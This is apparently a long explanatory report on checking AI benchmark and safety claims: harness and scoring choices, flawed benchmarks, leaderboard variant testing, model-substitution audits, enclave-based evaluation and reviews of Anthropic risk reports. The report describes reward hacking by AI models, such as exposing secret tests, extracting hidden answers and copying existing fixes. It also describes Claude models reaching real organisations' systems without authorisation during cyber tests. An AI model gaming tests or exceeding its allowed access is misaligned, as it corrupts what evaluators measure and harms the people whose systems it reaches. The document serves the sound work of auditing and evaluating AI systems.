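| Computing | Much more than usual | Epoch's standard limits |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's |
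| Problems | 180, from the November 2024 edition | 290, from the February 2025 edition |

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. Chen chose the higher figure for the livestream. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, who said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness.

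Results on a second benchmark support the view that the model version mattered. ARC Prize tested the preview in December and later found the released o3 significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the FrontierMath gap came from the version and how much from the computing power, test harness or set of problems. A tester with access to the preview could have found out by changing one of these at a time.

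Another problem with the 25% claim was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said they "deserved to know who might have access to their work".

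OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Outsiders cannot check such a promise, and it does not rule out other uses. For example, a company could test several versions of a model on the problems and keep the best one. The April result is some evidence that OpenAI kept its word, since a model trained on the solutions should have scored much higher than 10%.

Epoch's remedy was the set of 50 problems with secret solutions, which it was still finalising in January 2025, a month after the o3 demonstration. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems.

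These problems are only partly "held-out", because OpenAI receives the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. A stricter set would keep the questions secret too, at least until the day of the test. It would also need a different funder, or a contract that denies the funder access.

### Two ARC Prize scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the new model headline scores of 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness.

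The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps between moves. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the model generates private reasoning before each one. With the Standard harness, it can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the private reasoning from move to move and summarise the conversation when it grows too long.

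| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

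Astra scored higher with memory at the lowest reasoning effort than without memory at the highest. The runs with memory were also cheaper, presumably because the model did not have to work out the game again before every move.

The Standard score is for comparing models from different companies and seeing which company is ahead, since every model gets the same plain interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well Astra plays when it can use the features its maker designed for it, so it matters more to someone deciding whether to build a product on Astra.

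Two months earlier, Bigio and Sanders had argued for OpenAI's own settings in the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They reported that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped old moves once the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. They added that OpenAI trains its models with this memory of earlier reasoning and moves, and that ChatGPT uses it too.

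This is a good argument, because the human players who set the baseline remembered their earlier moves and the memory features contain nothing specific to the games. But ARC Prize can't inspect the reasoning that Astra carries forward. And if every company brings its own harness, a difference in scores may come from the harness rather than the model.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, still a huge improvement.

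Two details of the procedure deserve criticism. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the 99.9% is the highest of six similar results, which average 98.3%. Its policy also caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more. ARC Prize should have explained the exception, because a rival held to the cap would get less computing power.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Even with the right model and harness, a tester can get three very different results depending on how it scores cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 programming tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

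GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
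|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the scoring can have such a large effect. Say a model tries ten 16-hour tasks. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the tester leaves out the four tasks, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 16 hours. When the rate is still well above 50% on the longest tasks, the tester has to extend the curve beyond the data to find where it crosses 50%, which is how an estimate can reach 270 hours.

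None of the three rules measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task, which may be wrong. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out can bias the result, because a model may cheat mainly on tasks that are hard for it, and for several of the longest tasks it left METR with no data. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so its conclusion rested partly on self-reported results.

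A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the test again. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes how Cursor, which sells a programming tool, used an AI agent to read transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks come from real software projects where developers have already fixed the problem. In 63% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 passed, the model had found the existing fix instead of working one out. Cursor then hid the projects' history and restricted internet access. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), another software vendor.

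If Cursor had counted every retrieved fix as a failure, the score would have been about 32%. The second run suggests that the model could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. Cursor competes with Anthropic's programming tool, so an outsider should repeat the test, but Hyrax reports that Cursor's own model had a similar drop in score.

### Faulty benchmarks

Companies and testers mark a model's answers with the same answer key, so if the key is faulty, their scores can agree and both be wrong. In 2026, audits of three leading benchmarks found serious faults in each.

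OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The model o3 had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

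Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved tasks legitimately could hardly score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that its model tended to fail, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recite parts of the tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. An independent tester would have reproduced these successes without noticing anything wrong.

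OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and engineers had found 249. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. Its author had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

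The best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have been passing some of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests accepted incomplete work. Another likely reason is that models looked up answers, of the kind Cursor found.

FrontierMath had a similar problem. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected edition, dated 12 June in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, changed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

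Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections, while the order of the models stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore distorted claims about how much mathematics a model could do more than claims about which model was better. OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% for o3 came from the uncorrected problems, and both were probably too low. On Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. The 98% that OpenAI reported there for Astra in September would have been practically impossible on the old edition, so a chart should not mix scores from the two editions.

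## Showing that the tested system is the one customers get

An accurate test can still mislead customers if the company sells them a different system from the one tested. The product may have different weights, a different number format or a different system prompt (the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation). Customers normally cannot see any of these.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

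LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, on a scale where a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the votes.

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) copied to his blog, Meta claimed that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score ranked second. A week later, the version Meta had released ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

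In the more than 2,000 contests that LMArena published, the experimental version of Maverick gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. It fell to fifth place when LMArena corrected for style. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but a developer who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have downloaded the released version, which ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautions that many scores were close together and that some popular Anthropic models ranked below older rivals, so 32nd place doesn't mean that the released model was bad.

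In January 2026, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta's AI work, but his account fits what LMArena found.

### Picking the best of many variants

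The experimental version was one of many models Meta tested on LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of 2 million LMArena contests with about 5,800 that the researchers collected from the site in early 2025. It traces 27 unnamed models to Meta in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google between January and March. Including LMArena's separate leaderboard for images brings Meta's total to 43. A company could withdraw any of these models without publishing the model's score.

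Testing several variants and publishing only the highest score inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because some will score too high by luck. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the company can expect to publish a score about 15 points too high.

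The standard error depends on the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, it is about 347 ÷ √votes.

| Equally good variants | Best score, in standard errors above the true value | Excess with 1,200 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
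| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still gets a better rank from that error.

The two sides disagree widely about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that testing 10 variants added about 100 points in a simulation, but in their main text they report that 20 variants added about 50. Arena pointed out that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate is 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table. Luck therefore probably adds 10 to 20 points, enough to gain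 a few places but far too little to explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd.

Real differences between variants add to the gain. If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error is also 10, the winner will score about 22 points above the average, and half of that lead will be luck. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and that new votes soon remove the luck. This is a fair defence when the company releases the winner, but Meta released a different version, so even the real part of the lead didn't help its customers. A variant that wins votes with emoticons may also be no better at anything else.

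The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. It says that only a few companies seemed to know about private testing. Arena replies that its rules have been public since March 2024 and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025.

Private testing also gives companies more of the users' prompts, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. When Singh's team trained a model on a mix with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

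The rules have since become stricter. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) marked scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough post-release votes had arrived. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, lets a company publish a score up to two weeks before general release, but only if the company confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model.

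These rules would have stopped Meta from using the experimental version's score. However, the version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* in force in late October 2026 still lets companies test several variants in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published. The rules also don't specify how Arena would find out that a released model differs from the tested one.

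### Detecting a substituted model

The same problem arises after release. Many companies rent out access to models with public weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen. A dishonest provider can advertise one model, answer some requests with a cheaper one and keep the savings. A customer who sees only text would hardly notice.

An auditor can run an honest copy of the advertised model and compare its answers with the provider's. But honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose their own temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. Early tests handled these differences badly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines a method that compares the two sets of answers as a whole, and reports that it usually missed the compression of small models. With larger models, the method did no better than chance when the provider substituted only a fifth of the answers.

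Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look instead for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write:

1. The auditor sends the provider 200 ordinary prompts and saves the answers.
2. The auditor's own copy of the model reads each answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal.
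3. Each answer gets a score, z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation.
4. The auditor adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the z scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most honest differences, since a provider's settings tend to shift all its answers together.
5. The auditor counts the answers with a z above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many. The limit comes from simulated audits of 16 to 19 honest configurations and was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

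The table shows how often the test caught a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of requests with another model.

| Model used in secret | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model of the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper model of the same family | 73% | 100% |
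| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own service | 42% | 0% |

Mei and colleagues also tried the test on 26 real providers that they considered honest. It wrongly flagged only three of them in more than 1% of audits, and the highest rate for any provider was 7%. An audit cost at most 16 cents in fees and took at most eight minutes on one chip. Two older methods, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught none of the 10% substitutions in the conditions where Mei and colleagues compared them. However, Mei and colleagues had adapted the older methods themselves.

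The test has not yet caught a provider cheating in practice. Mei and colleagues built the dishonest batches by mixing real answers from the cheaper models with answers from their own copy of the advertised one. The secret model's settings also matter a lot. In the last two rows of the table, the same old release was fairly easy to detect from one provider and undetectable from another. The test can also miss compression. Eight providers openly served versions with about four bits per weight, and with short answers the test flagged each of them in at most 1.3% of audits.

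Even an imperfect test limits what a provider can gain. Replacing 10% of answers with a model that costs half as much saves only 5%. Replacing 25% saves 12.5%, but the test catches the provider in at least 73% of audits, except when the provider uses the last model in the table with long answers.

A flag does not prove fraud. One provider openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Faulty software can also look like substitution. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, found that its K2 model behaved differently across providers, and it published a program for checking them. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program replays a fixed set of conversations in which the model may call outside tools, such as a search engine. It then checks whether the provider's model calls tools in the same cases as Moonshot's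 own service and whether the calls are correctly formatted.

In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results for 15 November 2025, all 1,703 tool calls from one provider, Fireworks, had the right format, as did all 1,958 from Moonshot's service. But vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that tool calling was broken when a developer first ran K2 on vLLM, an open-source program. The developer was using the official weights, so a customer would have been wrong to suspect a cheaper model.

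Testing tool calls reveals only some faults. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* adds mathematics problems with long answers, which expose cache errors and losses from compression, and promises a public ranking of providers. Moonshot has good reason to protect its model's reputation, but it also competes with the providers it ranks and uses its own service as the standard for tool calls. An outsider should repeat the checks with the public weights and test Moonshot's service too.

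None of this works directly on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare it with. An evaluator who gets early access can save several answers to each of a few hundred ordinary prompts, then send the same prompts again after the release. A large difference between the two sets of answers would justify asking the company what it changed, but a small one would be hard to interpret because a new system prompt could cause it.

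### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave can identify the tested model more reliably while keeping each side's information secret. The enclave is a protected part of a computer, and the chip encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip can use this key to sign a record, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the software running in the enclave. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

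Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a company and an evaluator can use an enclave together:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each side requests an attestation and compares the hash with that of the software both have agreed on. A fresh random number in the request prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation.
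3. The company sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and the scoring code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may contain blacked-out parts, but a program checks that these call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.
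6. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

The evaluator never sees the weights and the company never sees the questions, so a held-out set stays secret even after the test.

Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model from Google DeepMind. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, supplied questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions, which came from a reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

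An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against them. The pilot fell short of the design because the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and ran the service that checked the attestations. A stricter test would use a rival's cloud. Some of Google's code was also too hard to rewrite with approved functions, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect all of it. Google would still have had to cheat deliberately to read the questions, which made the pilot much safer than sending them to an ordinary paid service.

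*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a record that outsiders can use to identify the tested model, whereas *Double Blind Evals* is mainly about secrecy. The enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the questions, signs the hashes together with the score, and publishes the signed record in a public log. If the company later tests a different model, the hash of the weights will be different, so the company cannot pass off the old score as the new model's.

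They built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics chip, so it was slow and expensive:

| | Enclave without a graphics chip | Ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Time for a test of 1 million tokens | 6.3 days | 1.4 hours |
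| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 48 times as much, but a million-token test would still cost only $58. The wait is the bigger drawback. The lower score also matters, because Schnabl and colleagues had compressed the model to four bits per weight to fit the enclave's memory. The signed record was accurate, but it described the compressed model. Their design includes a separate record that proves one model is a compressed copy of another, but it can't prove that the two behave alike.

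Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which removes most of these drawbacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between several chips, so larger models can fit. Trask and colleagues say that handling models spread over many machines is still future work. They also found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

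These enclaves are weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that their makers have given up some protection against physical attacks to make them faster. A company that tests its model in its own building could exploit this weakness.

### From the tested model to the deployed one

A signed test record proves what one set of weights scored on one test, but not that the company uses those weights to answer customers. To prove that, the company has to serve the model from an enclave too. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, this second enclave hashes the weights when it loads them and does not start if the hash differs from the one in the test record. Each customer then receives a signed statement that links the answer to the tested model.

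Parts of this already exist as a product. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its system prompt are approved. Including the system prompt is sensible because the same weights can behave quite differently with other instructions.

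A hash also can't show customers whether a change was a harmless repair or a new model, because any edit to the weights changes it. A company that updates its model every few weeks would need to repeat the test each time or persuade the tester that the old result still applies. Repeating the test is practical if it is automated, but not if it takes weeks of expert work.

Other weaknesses are unrelated to the hash. If the evaluator writes poor prompts or allows the model too little time to think, the enclave will still sign a score that understates what the model can do. This is harder to notice because neither side can see everything the other brought. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. And a company can have a second, untested model outside the enclave. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat the search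 for undeclared computing as a separate task, and consider whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies as well as technology. They judge that methods built into AI chips still face unsolved technical problems.

### Samples, revisions and production chips

The same question applies to chips, but a hash can't verify a chip's performance. Chips of the same design differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfect, unlike copies of a model, which are identical. Makers sort chips by quality, and a company can pick the best ones for a demonstration.

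The design may also change. The revised Jalapeño chips that OpenAI plans to install in 2027 should be faster than the engineering samples it tested in August. But a revision can make a chip slower, for example if the maker lowers the clock speed so that more chips pass inspection. A tester should record the revision, clock speed, power limit and firmware (the software built into the chip), and the maker should repeat the test when any of them changes. MLPerf's "available" category helps buyers a little, because it excludes systems that customers can't yet get.

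An attestation can prove that a chip is genuine and identify the firmware it runs, but it can't show how fast the chip is. To check speed, a buyer has to test chips chosen at random from the actual delivery. If one chip in ten is slower than promised, a sample of 22 has about a 90% chance of including at least one slow chip (1 − 0.9^22), compared with about 41% for a sample of five.

The buyer can write this test into the contract, using the same model, software and load as the advertised result, and withhold part of the payment until the delivered chips pass. A customer who rents computing by the hour has less control, because the cloud company may assign a different machine each time. That customer can run a short speed test at the start of each rental and keep the results.

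## Testing a safety claim and the argument behind it

Outsiders can't rerun a benchmark to check a company's claim that its new model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They can test the model shortly before its release, review the company's written case that the risk is low, or investigate after something has gone wrong. METR did all three in 2026. All three tend to be called safety testing, but they need different evidence and support different conclusions.

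| Job | What the outsider examines | Time taken in a 2026 case | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test | How the model does on chosen tasks | 10 business days (Claude Opus 5.5) | The least that the model can do |
| Review of the written case | The company's argument and evidence | About seven weeks (Anthropic's February report) | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |
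| Incident inquiry | Records of what the AI agents did | Six days on site over two and a half weeks (OpenAI) | What happened, and part of the reason |

### Testing a model before release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. METR (2026) had tested it beforehand in these steps:

1. METR set two questions. Would Opus 5.5 dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic? And had AI already done so while Anthropic was developing the model?
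2. Anthropic gave METR access through its API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to a model, for 10 business days.
3. METR ran five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments.
4. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic printed it in the system card, the document it publishes with each new model.

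METR called the work preliminary. It did not check whether Anthropic had kept to any threshold in its own policies, and it took no view on the model's alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's researchers, and that internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development over a sustained period. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". This is weaker than confirmation, though easily mistaken for it, because many different findings would be consistent with the determination. METR had also said that it was not verifying any threshold. Its second question was about the company rather than the model, so METR could not have answered it from ten days with the model.

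A test depends as much on what the company supplies as on how much time the testers have. For the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning text it generates while working), a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

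Safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is. If a model could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of them at random, a tester who counts refusals as failures would report 30%. Testing with safeguards on measures what a customer can get out of the product, so a test without them comes closer to measuring what the model can do. Anyone summarizing a test should say whether the safeguards were on, because a low score with them on doesn't show what the model could do if someone stole the weights or found a way around the safeguards.

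Tests without safeguards are also dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the open internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, separately reported an incident of unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber testing of Claude Mythos 5. An evaluator who asks for a version without safeguards should therefore have to show that the test environment is sealed.

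Longer tasks make the time limit harder to work within. If a task takes a model two days, an evaluator with ten days can run many copies at once but has little time to find a fault in the harness, fix it and start again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

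### Reviewing the company's written case

In its published risk reports, Anthropic uses evidence to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. An outside reviewer then assesses whether the argument is sound.

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rests on eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that Anthropic does not know about. Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm from such misalignment if it existed. If the first phrase means 2% and the second means 60%, the chance of a misaligned model whose harm Anthropic would not mitigate is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. The same phrases could also mean 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%, about three times as much. A reviewer who accepts every claim may therefore still disagree with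 the company about the overall risk.

METR began reviewing these documents in 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages removed from the public one.

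The review it published in May 2026 is the most instructive, because METR agreed with the conclusion and rejected the argument. Anthropic had claimed in its February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the dates:

1. On 6 March, Anthropic sent a small METR team a confidential supplement, and the two sides discussed it in a shared chat channel.
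2. On 25 March, METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements.
3. On 14 April, it sent a draft of the review.
4. On 27 April, it sent two finished versions. One judged the report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.
5. Anthropic checked both for confidential material and removed nothing. METR published them on 8 May.

METR picked out the main claims and judged each on three criteria. Adequacy of information means the company explains its evidence clearly and leaves no gap that it could easily fill. Analytical rigour means the reasoning supports the claim and the company does not overstate the strength of its evidence. Agreement means METR believes the claim, whether because of the report or for another reason. On each of the first two criteria, METR could rate a claim as sufficient, as having significant issues that do not undermine the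 report's key conclusion, or as having critical issues that would make METR disagree with that conclusion.

The best feature of the method is that reviewers judge whether they agree with a company's safety claim separately from how rigorous its argument is. A company can be right by luck even when its argument is weak, and a reviewer who gives only one overall verdict will hide that.

### A survey of 16 people

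Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, that such automation would be an early sign of automation in other fields, and that the risk was therefore low for the time being. Most of Anthropic's own tests could no longer support the first claim because its models had reached the top of the scale. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

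The lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in a percentage.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But a company that questions only the alarming answers can only make the result more reassuring, because it wouldn't contact an employee who had chosen the lowest answer by mistake.

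Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and METR objected. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error and dropped the objection from the updated version.

The survey's wording was biased in the same direction. It opened by telling employees that the survey would help Anthropic rule a higher risk level in or out, and a table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both the wording and the small sample of 16 minor issues. But if 15% of all suitable employees thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 7% of the time (0.85^16).

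More fundamentally, METR doubted that employees could answer such a question at all. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about their own work. It was even more sceptical of their guesses about the most anyone could do with a model they had hardly used.

Even a perfect survey would not have made the argument sound, because full automation is the wrong test. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose only the direction, research could speed up enormously and bring the same dangers. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated, for example, the development of biological weapons.

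METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of science. Public use provides good evidence, but that evidence cannot help a company decide whether to release a model, and it is never available for a model that only the company's staff use.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

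Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed two sections of the report.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
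| Subject | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Risks from automated research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The internal version, extensive other confidential data, staff interviews |
| Depth | "Relatively lightweight", in METR's words | 11 weeks of access |
| Verdict on the risk | Low | Low |
| Main disagreement | The methodology | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

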